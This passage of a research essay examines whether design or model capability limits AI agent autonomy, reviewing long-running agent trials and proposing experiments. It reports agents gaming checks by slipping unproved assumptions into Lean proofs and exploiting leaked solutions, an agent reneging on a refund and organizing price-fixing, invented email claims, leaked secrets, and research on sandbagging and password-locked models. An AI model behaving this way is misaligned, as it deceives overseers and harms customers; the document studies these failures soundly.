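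These experiments usually give agents the same permissions in every condition. Arjmandi, for example, switched off the approval steps in the commercial harnesses and ran each agent in an isolated virtual machine, where it could do no harm. This is a sensible way to compare harnesses, but it removes the restriction that developers most often keep in their products. None of these studies compared agents that had to ask before acting with agents that didn't, on both the work they did and the damage they caused.

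The tasks are also short. Lewis stopped each attempt after eight minutes and Arjmandi after 20. Arjmandi's limit cut off 81 attempts, and in 22 of those the agent had already written a fix that passed the tests but had not ended the attempt itself. Someone watching might have noticed and stopped the agent. Without a time limit, an unwatched agent could have kept spending money or broken the fix.

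Experiments that vary one part of autonomy at a time can miss problems that appear only when parts are combined. In a trial run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a setup mistake left the official solutions hidden in the project's history. Agents that kept their memory found them during the early tasks and had a perfect score by the third. Agents that started fresh each time had the same access but never exploited it, because every reset erased what they had found.

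## Trials of agents left running for days

Every agent in the harness experiments had a task, and most of the experiments stopped each attempt within minutes or hours. In 2025 and 2026, several groups let agents run for days or weeks, sometimes with no task. These agents did best when something other than the model could catch their mistakes.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of his proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic reports that they took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of code.

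People did almost none of the mathematics. According to Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and otherwise only occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who set up the project, sent instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon." The agents split the theorem into smaller statements, checked one another's statements and proved them.

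A message like that takes seconds to write but could redirect dozens of agents for a day, so the number of messages is a poor measure of how much the agents needed Peng.

Peng's larger contribution was Prove2Me, a platform his group at Columbia University had designed before the successful run. It links each statement to the smaller ones it depends on, so that any agent can look up what still needs proving. In earlier attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia lab, explains that they duplicated work without the platform's shared graph. Anthropic credits the switch to Prove2Me for the turnaround and does not mention a change of model. If the model was the same, it was already capable of more than the earlier harness allowed.

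Lean rejects invalid proofs, but it can't detect that an agent is trying to prove a false statement. The agents had to find false statements themselves, usually by having other agents check a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the ninth day, they found a false statement, corrected it and proved the whole branch of the argument that depended on it, all in under three hours. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only reasoned about.

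The agents were much worse at predicting how long their work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening. A step they expected to take "weeks" took two hours and 16 minutes. Bad estimates did little harm here because the agents had one goal and kept working on it. Such errors would matter more for an agent that had to decide whether a project was worth starting.

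### The same theorem with 1,000 agents

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher steering the work. A team of 1,000 agents, running on an early version of Fable 5.2, proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours. It used a third as many output tokens as the August team, and its proof was a seventh as long. The agents coordinated through an ordinary database, where they claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work.

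People had supplied a good deal in advance:

- a list of 60 statements to prove, made up of the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it
- the definitions those statements use, and a one-sentence sketch of the classical route
- 47 lemmas that the August agents had already proved
- a hierarchy of one lead and 999 helpers, with instructions for the lead to divide up the work

The harness also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going.

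The November agents had less help during the run and more help before it. The model, the harness and the number of agents also changed, so it is impossible to tell which of these made the second run faster. Martin calls it a toy experiment, but it suggests that a newer model can manage with general-purpose tools where an older one needed a specialized platform. Similarly, Opus 4.5 no longer needed the context resets that engineers had built for Sonnet 4.5.

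The hierarchy may have mattered. In August, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reported that agents have trouble when they must treat one another as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. The reminders may also have helped, since Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* still lists turns ending before the work is done as a problem developers may see. Either a person or a timer can fix this by sending "continue".

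The November run is weaker evidence about duration than the August one, because no agent had to stay on track for much more than a day. The 1,000 agents produced around two billion output tokens in total, or about two million each on average. Adding agents makes a proof faster to finish because they can work on many parts at once, but it would not speed up a month of running a shop, where the agent has to wait for customers to come in.

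### The enormous theorem in 24 days

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a version of the proof in Lean that is 43.1 million lines long. Engineers and mathematicians at the company had produced it in 24 days by directing dozens of agents.

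People at Axiom directed the agents, intervening much more than Peng did. The Chinese technology site 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) gives the most detailed account. On October 1, Axiom drew up a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 specific tasks, and agents began claiming tasks the next day. People then had to deal with three problems.

Agents sometimes made a statement easier to prove by adding an unproved assumption to it. Lean accepted the result because the proof was valid if the assumption held. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines of code that relied on such assumptions.

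On October 13, dozens of agents wrote code all day but completed only one task. The remaining problems were so complex that the agents had trouble judging how many important steps they had solved and how much work remained. Axiom divided the work into smaller tasks and required the agents to explain how the pieces would fit together.

**A mistake in the literature.** Agents found a counterexample to a step in a 1986 paper by John Walter. Axiom consulted two experts, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and a theory that Solomon had proposed in 1976 provided the key idea for a new route. The agents then worked out and proved a new theorem that the route required. (Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter path that didn't need it.)

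The stall is the most worrying of these for anyone who wants to leave agents unattended. All the agents were busy, and each may have been doing sensible work on its own piece. Without people watching the overall progress, they might have continued this way for days. A better harness might have helped, since Prove2Me's graph gave the Fermat agents a running record of what was left to prove. But how useful a graph is depends on how well the agents have split the problem, and Axiom's trouble was with the split.

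| | Fermat, August | Fermat, November | Finite simple groups, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal | People | People | People |
| Who divided the work at the start | Agents | People listed 60 statements, and agents split them further | Axiom drew up a plan of about 380 tasks |
| Who set priorities during the run | Agents, with occasional instructions | Agents | People and agents |
| Who corrected the course | Mostly agents | Agents | People, after the hidden assumptions and the stall |

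*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), Axiom's website for the proof, lists 31 contributors. That is a lot of people for dozens of agents, but some may have worked only on the general software and not on this run. A proper comparison of the projects would require knowing how many hours people spent on each and what they did in that time.

Anyone can recheck these proofs with a computer, so it hardly matters that the companies announcing them had an interest in the result. That interest matters more for the claims about human help, which come almost entirely from the same companies. A company is also more likely to announce a long run that worked than one that failed. A single success is compatible with a very unreliable method, since a method that works 5% of the time could still work on the only attempt. Anthropic does disclose some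 failures, including the early attempts in August. It also reports that more than half of its runs with 100 agents on one shared machine had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

Formalization also suits agents well because mathematicians had already worked out the proof, the work splits into thousands of pieces, and a computer can check each piece exactly. Few other jobs have all of these advantages.

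### When the checks are weaker

Software tests check work less completely than Lean does, but agents can still use them to keep going. In an earlier experiment, an engineer at Anthropic had 16 agents build a C compiler, which translates code written in C into instructions a computer can run. The harness was a loop a few lines long that started a new session each time the last one ended. The engineer prompted Claude to break the problem into pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and continue until the result was perfect. The agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost about $20,000. Shutting down its loop was about the only way an agent could have stopped, and one agent accidentally ran a command that did so.

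This makes it hard to explain the session limit by engineering difficulty alone. Any programmer could have written that loop in 2023, but the loop would not have enabled a model to still make progress in the thousandth session.

People were more closely involved in a two-week effort to speed up Claude's website and desktop app. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and G., 2026) describes a Slack channel where Claude had standing instructions to monitor performance, fix problems on its own initiative and propose projects. Claude worked for many hours at a time, sometimes overnight, and the team merged more than 3,000 changes without a customer-facing incident or a rollback.

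The team began with about 20 projects that people had picked and met 12 of its 13 targets by the third day. Claude's own proposals then grew into full projects that took the results far past the original targets. This is some of the better evidence that a recent model can find useful work, though usefulness was unusually easy to measure here, in milliseconds saved. People also gave Claude important leads. One engineer asked whether they could count the instructions a program executes instead of timing it, and Claude replied within eight minutes with several ways to do so.

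People approved every change, but there were more than 200 a day, so some of those approvals must have been quick. Claude Code users approve nearly all permission requests anyway. According to the standing instructions, the ultimate goal was for Claude to become as autonomous as possible, but "today we know that isn't yet possible."

A game's quality is harder to measure than a website's speed. *From one Claude Code session to a team of agents* (Corwin, 2026) describes agents that work on Corwin's game around the clock on several computers. A year earlier, he spent an hour a night struggling to add one feature. Now he merges about eight sets of changes a day and spends his evening hour playing the result. A test can confirm that a boat in the game floats, but Corwin still has to play to find out whether sailing it is fun.

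### Running a shop

A business can measure its success by its bank balance, but a mistake may not show up there for weeks. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office as part of Project Vend, an experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

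Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, let employees talk it into discounts, and ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. It told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Around April 1 it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

By December 2025 the shop had moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and few weeks still ended in a loss. The agent was still easy to persuade. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans onion futures in the United States. It also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the agent to give away nearly everything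 and to buy a PlayStation.

The improvement doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because Anthropic changed the harness along with the model. It gave Claudius better tools for tracking stock and customers, and required it to check prices and delivery times before replying to a request. Anthropic thought these procedures were among the most useful changes. It also added a second agent as chief executive, but this helped less than one might hope because the second agent approved most requests for lenient treatment. Both agents ran on the same model, so they were likely to be swayed by the same kinds of stories.

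Vending-Bench, a simulation that Andon Labs released in February 2025, makes models easier to compare by giving them all the same setup. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on average, finishing with about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried it. But every model had some runs that failed. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, decided to close the business, and then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

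Andon Labs found no clear link between these collapses and the context window filling up, which casts doubt on the idea that more memory alone would have kept the agents on track.

A harder version, released in November 2025, runs for a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to cheat. Claude Opus 4.5 finished with about $5,000, and in February 2026 Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000, so even a model that stayed coherent for the whole year fell far short of what was possible. Dollar totals from this version can't be compared with those from the earlier one because the two differ too much.

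Opus 4.6 cheated, whereas the imaginary cybercrime of 2025 came from confusion. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and it organized competing agents to fix prices. The prompt had told it to do whatever it took to maximize its balance, and no real customer lost any money. Still, a confused agent soon ruins its business, while one that cheats competently could carry on for a long time before anybody noticed. Much stronger models have come out since, so these results are a guide to how the failures changed rather than to what current models would do.

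### The AI Village

The research group Sage launched the AI Village in April 2025. Several agents, each with its own computer, share a group chat and pursue a goal that people set, while the public watches. For the first goal, four agents chose a charity and raised about $2,000 for it in roughly a month. Viewers could talk to the agents at that stage and sometimes offered help, so the total is not a reliable measure of what the agents could do alone.

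By late 2025 the agents ran on newer models and were more active, which caused a different problem. Over two weeks, the Claude agents wrote about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained factual errors or invented claims, although many never reached anyone because the agents had also invented the addresses. In December, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 had the goal of performing random acts of kindness. It found the email address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, and sent him a thank-you note, which made him furious.

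The note was fluent, polite and addressed to the right person, but the agent misjudged whether a stranger would want to receive it. An always-on agent has to make this kind of judgment whenever it considers contacting someone. A higher score on coding tasks doesn't necessarily mean better judgment here, and Sage could fix the problem more easily with a rule against unsolicited email than by waiting for a new model.

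The Village has run for many months, but it is closer to a series of supervised sessions than to one unattended run, because its agents work for only a few hours on weekdays and people choose each new goal.

### Agents with no task

In 2025 the computer scientist Stefan Szeider gave agents a loop and a memory but no task. He ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each. None of the agents sat idle. Some produced projects over several cycles of the loop, some ran experiments on their own thinking, and some wrote about their own nature. What an agent did depended heavily on its model, and some models did the same kind of thing in every run.

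All six models ran in the same harness, so their training must account for much of the difference between them. A harness can wake an agent and let it choose what to do, but the choice depends largely on the model. Szeider studied how the agents behaved, and his results don't show whether any of their projects were useful to anyone. The results are also only a rough guide to current models, since they come from 18 runs on models from 2025.

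Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) describes an agent that has colleagues but no assigned task. Headlong, which the institute built with MIT, is an open-source harness whose core is less than 10,000 lines of code. The harness repeatedly prompts a model to choose its next thought, given its past thoughts. A thought can be a reflection or include a command, which the harness runs. Messages from people appear among the thoughts, and the agent decides whether to answer.

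A Headlong agent works in a chain of short runs, each of which schedules the next as it ends, though the institute describes the agent as never asleep. Unlike an agent on a timer, it isn't given a checklist to follow when a run starts.

Staff at the institute spent several weeks with a shared agent called Audel. On its first day, Audel messaged a team member, without being asked, about eight of their old, unfinished branches (separate copies of the code). Ten minutes later it messaged again to correct its count. Another time, it reviewed two colleagues' unfinished branches and found that one had a model's name written directly into the code.

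The corrected count is a small advantage of not stopping. An ordinary agent's turn would have ended with the first message, and the mistake would have stood until the team member found it. This agent kept running, so it had another chance to check its work. But if it had also had permission to delete the branches, it could have deleted some by mistake in the ten minutes before the correction.

These are useful actions that nobody requested, and the capability explanation would lead one to doubt that agents could take them. But the makers selected these few examples and gave no count of the messages that wasted people's time. Suppose reading and considering an unprompted message takes two minutes, and a useful one saves 15 minutes. The agent then saves time overall only if more than two in every 15 of its messages, or about 13%, are useful. Audel's share might be well above or well below that.

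Audel also had more direction than "no task" implies. It could see what its colleagues were working on and talk to them every day, and a new employee who knew that much could notice stale branches without being assigned to look for them. Szeider's agents had no team to help, which may explain why some of them wrote about themselves while Audel reviewed code, though the models and harnesses also differed.

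Other reports of unprompted work also leave out how often the agent gets it wrong. Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* describes how Devin, Cognition's coding agent, can watch a Slack channel and start on a problem without anyone tagging it. Silas Alberti of Cognition says Devin feels like a real engineer when it gets one of these problems right. An error rate would help readers decide whether to switch the feature on. Cognition had planned from the beginning for agents that run for hours, but in its first year the models "weren't there yet", which supports the capability explanation.

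A fair test would put different models in the same busy workplace and give them no instructions. People who didn't know which model was which would then rate everything the agents did, including their decisions to stay quiet. METR found that newer models are only borderline good enough at designing evaluations, which suggests that they might do unevenly on such a test.

Audel was bad at keeping secrets. Its conversations with everyone fed into one stream of thoughts, and when someone asked what it had been doing with a colleague, it often told them, although the staff had asked it not to. A model with better judgment might keep quiet more reliably. Separate sessions for each person would solve most of the problem without relying on judgment, because the agent can't repeat what isn't in its context. But they would also stop Audel from connecting one person's work with another's, which was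 a large part of what its colleagues enjoyed. For now, the institute treats anything people tell Audel as shared with the whole team.

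## Evidence that would separate the two explanations

The long trials usually changed the model, the harness and the amount of human help together, so it is hard to tell which change made a run succeed. Better evidence would come from changing one of these at a time, or from checking whether a limit was preventing anything. The two explanations lead to different predictions for six such tests.

| Test | If design is the limit | If capability is the limit |
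|---|---|---|
| Loosen a setting for random users and keep the model | Agents do more alone, with about as many errors | Errors rise, or people go back to supervising |
| Upgrade the model and keep the product | Autonomy barely changes | People step in less and agents get further alone |
| Audit approvals and interruptions | People rarely improve the outcome, and the agent rarely needed them to | People often prevent failures, or miss failures they should have prevented |
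| Let agents run past their usual stopping point | The extra work is worth having | The extra work is poor or harmful |
| Compare a lab's staff with its customers | Staff give the same model much more freedom, with good results | Staff supervise it about as much as customers do |
| Train a model lightly for long or self-started work | It improves after a few examples | It improves slowly or not at all |

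### Changing a setting at random

A company could give a random half of its users an agent that asks for approval before each action, and give the other half an agent that runs on the same model but doesn't ask. It would have to measure errors as well as autonomy, because removing the approval step makes the agent more autonomous by definition.

Companies already run experiments like this. In the *Wink* trial, Meta split its live traffic in half for 15 days, and the two halves differed only in the software around the coding agent. The published results cover engineers' interventions, failed tool calls, tokens and running time, but not the quality of the finished code, which a test of autonomy would need to measure.

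Serious errors are rare, so the test also needs many sessions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one serious error per 1,000 sessions to two, a company would need about 23,500 sessions in each group. A big developer could easily run that many, but a hospital testing its own agent could not.

Users can also change the setting they are assigned. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. If 40% of the people assigned to manual approval switched it off, and nobody in the other group switched it on, the measured difference between the groups would be only about 60% of the setting's effect.

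Some people may refuse to take part. METR (2026) had this problem when it randomly chose which tasks developers could use AI for. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most. An experiment on autonomy could similarly lose the users who had the most to gain from a freer agent. A staggered release might lose fewer of them, since everyone would eventually get the new setting and chance would only decide who got it first.

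Results without random assignment are hard to interpret. Schulz reports in *The productivity impact of coding agents* that after the coding tool Cursor made its agent the default mode, companies that used Cursor merged 39% more code changes, relative to the trend at companies that didn't. The share of changes they later reversed did not rise significantly. The design explanation predicts roughly this result. But the companies had chosen to use Cursor, and reversals include only the mistakes that somebody noticed and decided to undo.

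Anthropic's comparison of permission modes has a different problem because it measures harm as a share of the sessions that its safety system flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. If the system flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, the harmful share falls even when the number of harmful sessions stays the same. Users also mostly chose their own mode, so the sessions in each mode may differ in other ways.

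Even a clean experiment may give different answers for different tasks. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) kept one model fixed and varied how many times the agent could fail at tasks in a crafting game before it asked a person for help. The agent always succeeded at making a wooden sword when the limit was five failures or fewer. For a stone pickaxe, which takes more stages to make, its success rate dropped sharply once the limit went above three. The model was far weaker than today's best, but a company that averaged over all its users' tasks could easily miss a difference like this.

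### Upgrading only the model

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models in the OpenCode harness on 109 tasks rebuilt from real coding sessions. A language model simulated the user, with the original user's goals, and could respond whenever the agent finished a turn. Each explicit correction counted as one point and each gentler nudge as 0.2.

Better models needed less correction. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest, solved 63% of the tasks and drew 1.38 points of correction per attempt, while MiniMax-2.7, the weakest, solved 40% and drew 2.17. Across the seven models, the correlation between success and correction was −0.92. The capability explanation predicts this, but a user who comments on mistakes would be expected to comment more when there are more of them anyway. The strongest model still drew almost two-thirds as much correction as the weakest. The simulated user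 couldn't interrupt an agent mid-turn, so the benchmark doesn't capture one of the main ways real users limit autonomy.

A model upgrade can reduce one need for supervision and increase another. *Wink* found that, in Meta's product, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 13.2% of runs, compared with 18.7% for Sonnet 4.5, but got stuck in loops in 3.6% of runs, compared with 2.2%. A harness can detect and break loops fairly easily, so Opus may have needed a different harness to benefit fully from its improvement.

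Some of the best evidence from real use comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. One analysis covered only people who had started using Claude Code within three weeks of its release, so newcomers couldn't affect the trend. The tool's effect on how much code these developers committed fell and then leveled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of GitHub's autocomplete tool, whose model did not change during the period studied, showed no such rise.

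This is good evidence that the model mattered, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the model upgrade. Claude Code's harness was also changing, the data end about a month after Opus 4.5 was released, and the amount of code committed measures output more than autonomy.

People also take time to change how they use a better model. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) reports that developers using Cursor at 500 companies first gave improved models more of the same kind of work, and moved on to more complex tasks only after four to six weeks. This delay is another reason the smooth rise in Claude Code's turn length doesn't rule out an effect of better models. An upgrade test therefore has to run for a couple of months, and the company has to freeze the rest of the product for participants. That is technically simple but commercially annoying, since those users would miss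 every other improvement.

### Checking whether people's checks matter

If a person approves everything without reading it, an agent is already more autonomous than its settings suggest. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends auditing approvals by measuring how long they take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting wrong proposals to see whether reviewers notice, and using software to block the planted actions before they take effect. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands was this kind of audit, and its testers approved most of the commands.

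An agent may still need a check even if the current one catches almost nothing. Suppose users approve 970 of 1,000 proposed actions and reject 30. The company runs the rejected actions in a sandbox and finds that five would have done damage, then examines the approved actions and finds that 20 did. Users caught only five of the 25 harmful actions, so the check barely works. But 2.5% of the agent's proposals were harmful, so it isn't ready to work without a check. The design explanation holds only if the agent makes few harmful proposals, and planted commands can't measure that because they test the reviewers, not the agent.

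Interruptions need to be analyzed differently. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures how often people take over, when they do it, how much of the work they do, and whether they hand control back. Someone who takes two steps and hands back control was probably correcting the agent, while someone who keeps control may have lost patience or may have just wanted to finish the job themselves.

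None of these measures shows what the agent would have done if nobody had interrupted. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 coding sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that one of the most common problems was the user ending the session before the agent delivered anything useful. Such a session counts as a failure, but the agent might have produced a good result ten minutes later. To find out, a company could copy the agent's state when the user interrupts and let the copy continue in a sandbox.

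### Running past the stopping point

The same method works for agents that stop by themselves. A company could take a sample of finished coding sessions, tell a copy of each agent to continue for two more hours, and have programmers compare the two results without knowing which is which. They should grade the whole project, since an agent that keeps working can spoil work that was already good. The prompt should ask the agent to look for remaining problems and stop if there are none, because an instruction to "keep improving this" may lead to pointless changes.

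This test is easy to run on code and much harder to run on work that involves other people. A copy of an agent can't send a client a second version of the same email and see how the client reacts.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that sometimes treated its turn as finished after submitting a computing job, before it had a result. The researchers fixed nearly all failures like this by editing an instruction, without changing the model. This favors the design explanation, but they could write each fix only after seeing the failure, so somebody had to be watching. The agent also became cautious after its first bold idea failed, and without outside prompting it would have kept making safe, small changes however long it ran.

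### Comparing a lab with its customers

A lab's staff and its customers often use the same model under different rules. For example, auto mode was the default inside Anthropic while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. If the staff's agents work with much less supervision and the results are just as good, the model can evidently handle more autonomy than most customers allow.

In practice, the two groups, such as OpenAI's staff and its Codex customers, differ in much more than supervision. A fairer comparison would use similar workers on similar tasks, such as a lab's lawyers and a customer's lawyers. An even fairer test would give a random group of customers the lab's internal setup, including its permissions, connections to other software and lack of usage limits. This would be feasible with a few willing customers, though the lab might not want to share its internal tools.

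The comparison is more informative when the staff do supervise closely, because they have few other reasons to. The unaided success rates on OpenAI's own research tasks are the closest existing evidence.

### Training as a test for hidden ability

The last test comes from research on whether AI systems might hide dangerous abilities from safety testers. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained a fairly capable model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. They did this to create models with hidden abilities that they knew were present. They then tried to recover those abilities without using the password.

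On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also recovered hidden performance on others. Training on examples that were often wrong recovered less, no matter how many there were.

To test this for autonomy, researchers could train a model on a small number of records of good unattended work, such as an agent keeping a project going for a week or noticing a problem nobody had mentioned. If the model improved sharply after 20 examples, including on other kinds of work, it probably already had the ability. If it needed 20,000, the training was probably teaching it something new. Froger and colleagues did something similar when they used a modest amount of training to teach a small model to cope with a long history.

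Later work suggests caution about treating a failure to bring out an ability as evidence that the model lacks it. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 comparison by Hofstätter and colleagues, found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities but that activation steering, which adjusts a network's internal signals as it runs, could not. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) revisited that result and found a form of steering that worked as well as fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models, so the earlier failure came from the version of steering used.

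Fine-tuning can fail too. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tested two versions of a Mistral model, each with an ability suppressed by a different method. The table shows accuracy with a five-example prompt and after the better of two standard fine-tuning methods.

| How researchers suppressed the ability | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
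|---|---|---|
| Password | 58% | 39% |
| Circuit breaking, which disrupts the network's internal signals | 27% | 58% |

Someone who tried only one method would have badly underestimated one of the models. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Exploration Hacking* that reinforcement learning could fail to bring out an ability that training on examples recovered quickly. So slow improvement is weak evidence that an ability was absent, although rapid improvement is decent evidence that it was already present.

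Ordinary models pose a further difficulty. Greenblatt and colleagues knew what their models could do because they had hidden the ability themselves, but nobody knows whether a current model could run a business for a month. A partial solution is to give the same training to a weaker model that almost certainly lacks the ability. If the weaker model improves just as fast, the examples are teaching the skill rather than uncovering it. Good examples of month-long work are also scarce and expensive, and only the developers can run the training on the strongest models.

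### How much effort counts as "latent"

With enough training, a model could learn almost anything, so calling an ability latent means little without saying how much effort it takes to bring out. An ability that appears after a one-line change to the prompt is latent in a stronger sense than one that takes a month of training on thousands of chips.

Jang and colleagues suggest two definitions of a latent ability. Under the first, an ability is latent if the model shows it on a similar prompt. Under the second, it is latent if a model with nearly the same weights has it. Both definitions require someone to decide how similar the prompts or weights must be.

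A budget should also limit what the prompt or harness can supply. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, but not if the prompt effectively provides it. For example, asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary doesn't fairly test whether the model knows French words.

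In office work, it is harder to distinguish giving an agent the information it needs from doing part of its job. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) gave an agent the same 12 tasks with either brief or detailed instructions. The agent passed 24 of 49 checkpoints with brief instructions and 34 with detailed ones, which specified things like file locations and formats. An employee would know where the files are, so telling the agent seems fair. But if an agent needs someone to write out every step, that person is still doing part of the job.

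For the question of why agents work in sessions, a sensible effort budget might be whatever a product team can do in a few weeks without training a model: new prompts, tools, memory and permissions. Light training is a borderline case. Reporting results at several budgets would be more informative than arguing about where to draw the line, because the results would show whether a model improves mostly in the first afternoon or over the following month.

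### When the two causes work together

Even perfect tests might not identify a single cause. In an invented example, a company measures how many hours of useful unattended work its agent does each day, with two models and two designs.

| | Sessions that people start | Always-on |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 1.5 |
| New model | 2 | 8 |

Going from the old model in sessions to the new model always-on adds seven hours. Making the old model always-on adds half an hour, because it makes so many mistakes that somebody has to keep checking it. Using the new model in sessions adds an hour, because it finishes its work and then waits for a person. Those two gains total 1.5 hours, and the other 5.5 appear only when the company makes both changes.

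If the company changed the design first, it would record a gain of 0.5 hours from the design and then 6.5 from the model. If it changed the model first, it would record 1 hour from the model and then 6 from the design. The design would get 7% of the credit in the first case and 86% in the second, although the company started and finished in the same place. Averaging the two orders gives 3.25 hours to the design and 3.75 to the model, but this is just a rule for splitting credit and doesn't establish which change was really responsible.

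Multiplying the effects instead of adding hours does not solve the problem either. The design change multiplies the old model's output by 1.5, and the new model doubles output in sessions. Together they might be expected to triple output, but in this example it rises eightfold.

Real, incremental gains in capability could well produce a sudden change in what agents can usefully do. Willison (2026) wrote that incremental improvements had carried the models released in November 2025 across "an invisible capability line", opening up many harder coding problems. An always-on design could likewise go from nearly useless to very useful when models cross such a line.

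Demirer and colleagues found a similar interaction between AI and human effort. Developers who adopted all three generations of coding tools committed 180% more code changes but published only 30% more releases, because people still had to review and assemble the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. In their model, if code and human effort start with equal weight at one stage of production, even unlimited code raises that stage's output by only 0.5^(−1/3) − 1, or about 26%. This shows how improving one part of a process can achieve little while another part stays the same, but it doesn't estimate the interaction in the table, because they didn't study models and harnesses as separate inputs.

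A company can still ask which change would help most from where it is now. If it runs the new model in sessions, switching to the always-on design would add six hours a day, which is a large overhang. If it runs the old model always-on, a better model would add 6.5 hours, and further work on timers might add nothing. To estimate the joint effect, the company needs results for all four combinations of model and design. It usually lacks the result for the old model in the new design, which it can only measure before it retires that model.

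### Four parts, possibly four answers

Duration, initiation, persistence and permission each need their own version of these tests, because a model might be ready for more of one but not another.

For duration, the most direct test is to run agents past their stopping point. Testers should measure how much acceptable work an agent completes before it needs help, not how many hours it runs.

To test whether an agent can usefully start its own work, a company could give a random half of its users an agent that wakes on a timer, while the other half start theirs themselves. Both groups' agents would have read-only access, so that only the trigger differs. The company would count useful suggestions, useless interruptions and problems the agent missed. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) describes a five-day trial in which a coding assistant offered professional developers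 help at three moments: after an ambiguous prompt, after they declined an edit, and after they committed code. The designers picked these moments, so a trial like this tests their judgment more than the model's.

People may also dislike help they didn't request, even when it is good. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) studied this by having people imagine that ChatGPT or a colleague helped with a project, either when asked or unasked. The help was much the same either way, so the experiment could separate how people felt about getting unrequested help from what they thought of the help itself. In a real trial, independent graders and the users who receive the agent's suggestions should therefore both rate them. If graders like the suggestions but users ignore them, a better model may not solve the problem.

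**Persistence.** Testers can keep an agent's notes for some users and wipe them for others, then swap in a better model with the same notes. If the notes help the better model much more, the limit was the old model's ability to use them. If both models do badly, the notes may be missing important information, in which case the harness needs work. The trial has to last for months, because after two days with a user an agent has little worth remembering.

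Randomly varying an agent's permissions works well as a test if researchers also count the resulting harm carefully. A result for one permission may not apply to another, since an agent could be safe at editing files it can restore but too unreliable to send payments. The risk of a permission also depends on other parts of autonomy. A permission that is harmless while a person watches a ten-minute session could be dangerous for an agent that starts by itself at night and acts on a note it wrote months earlier.
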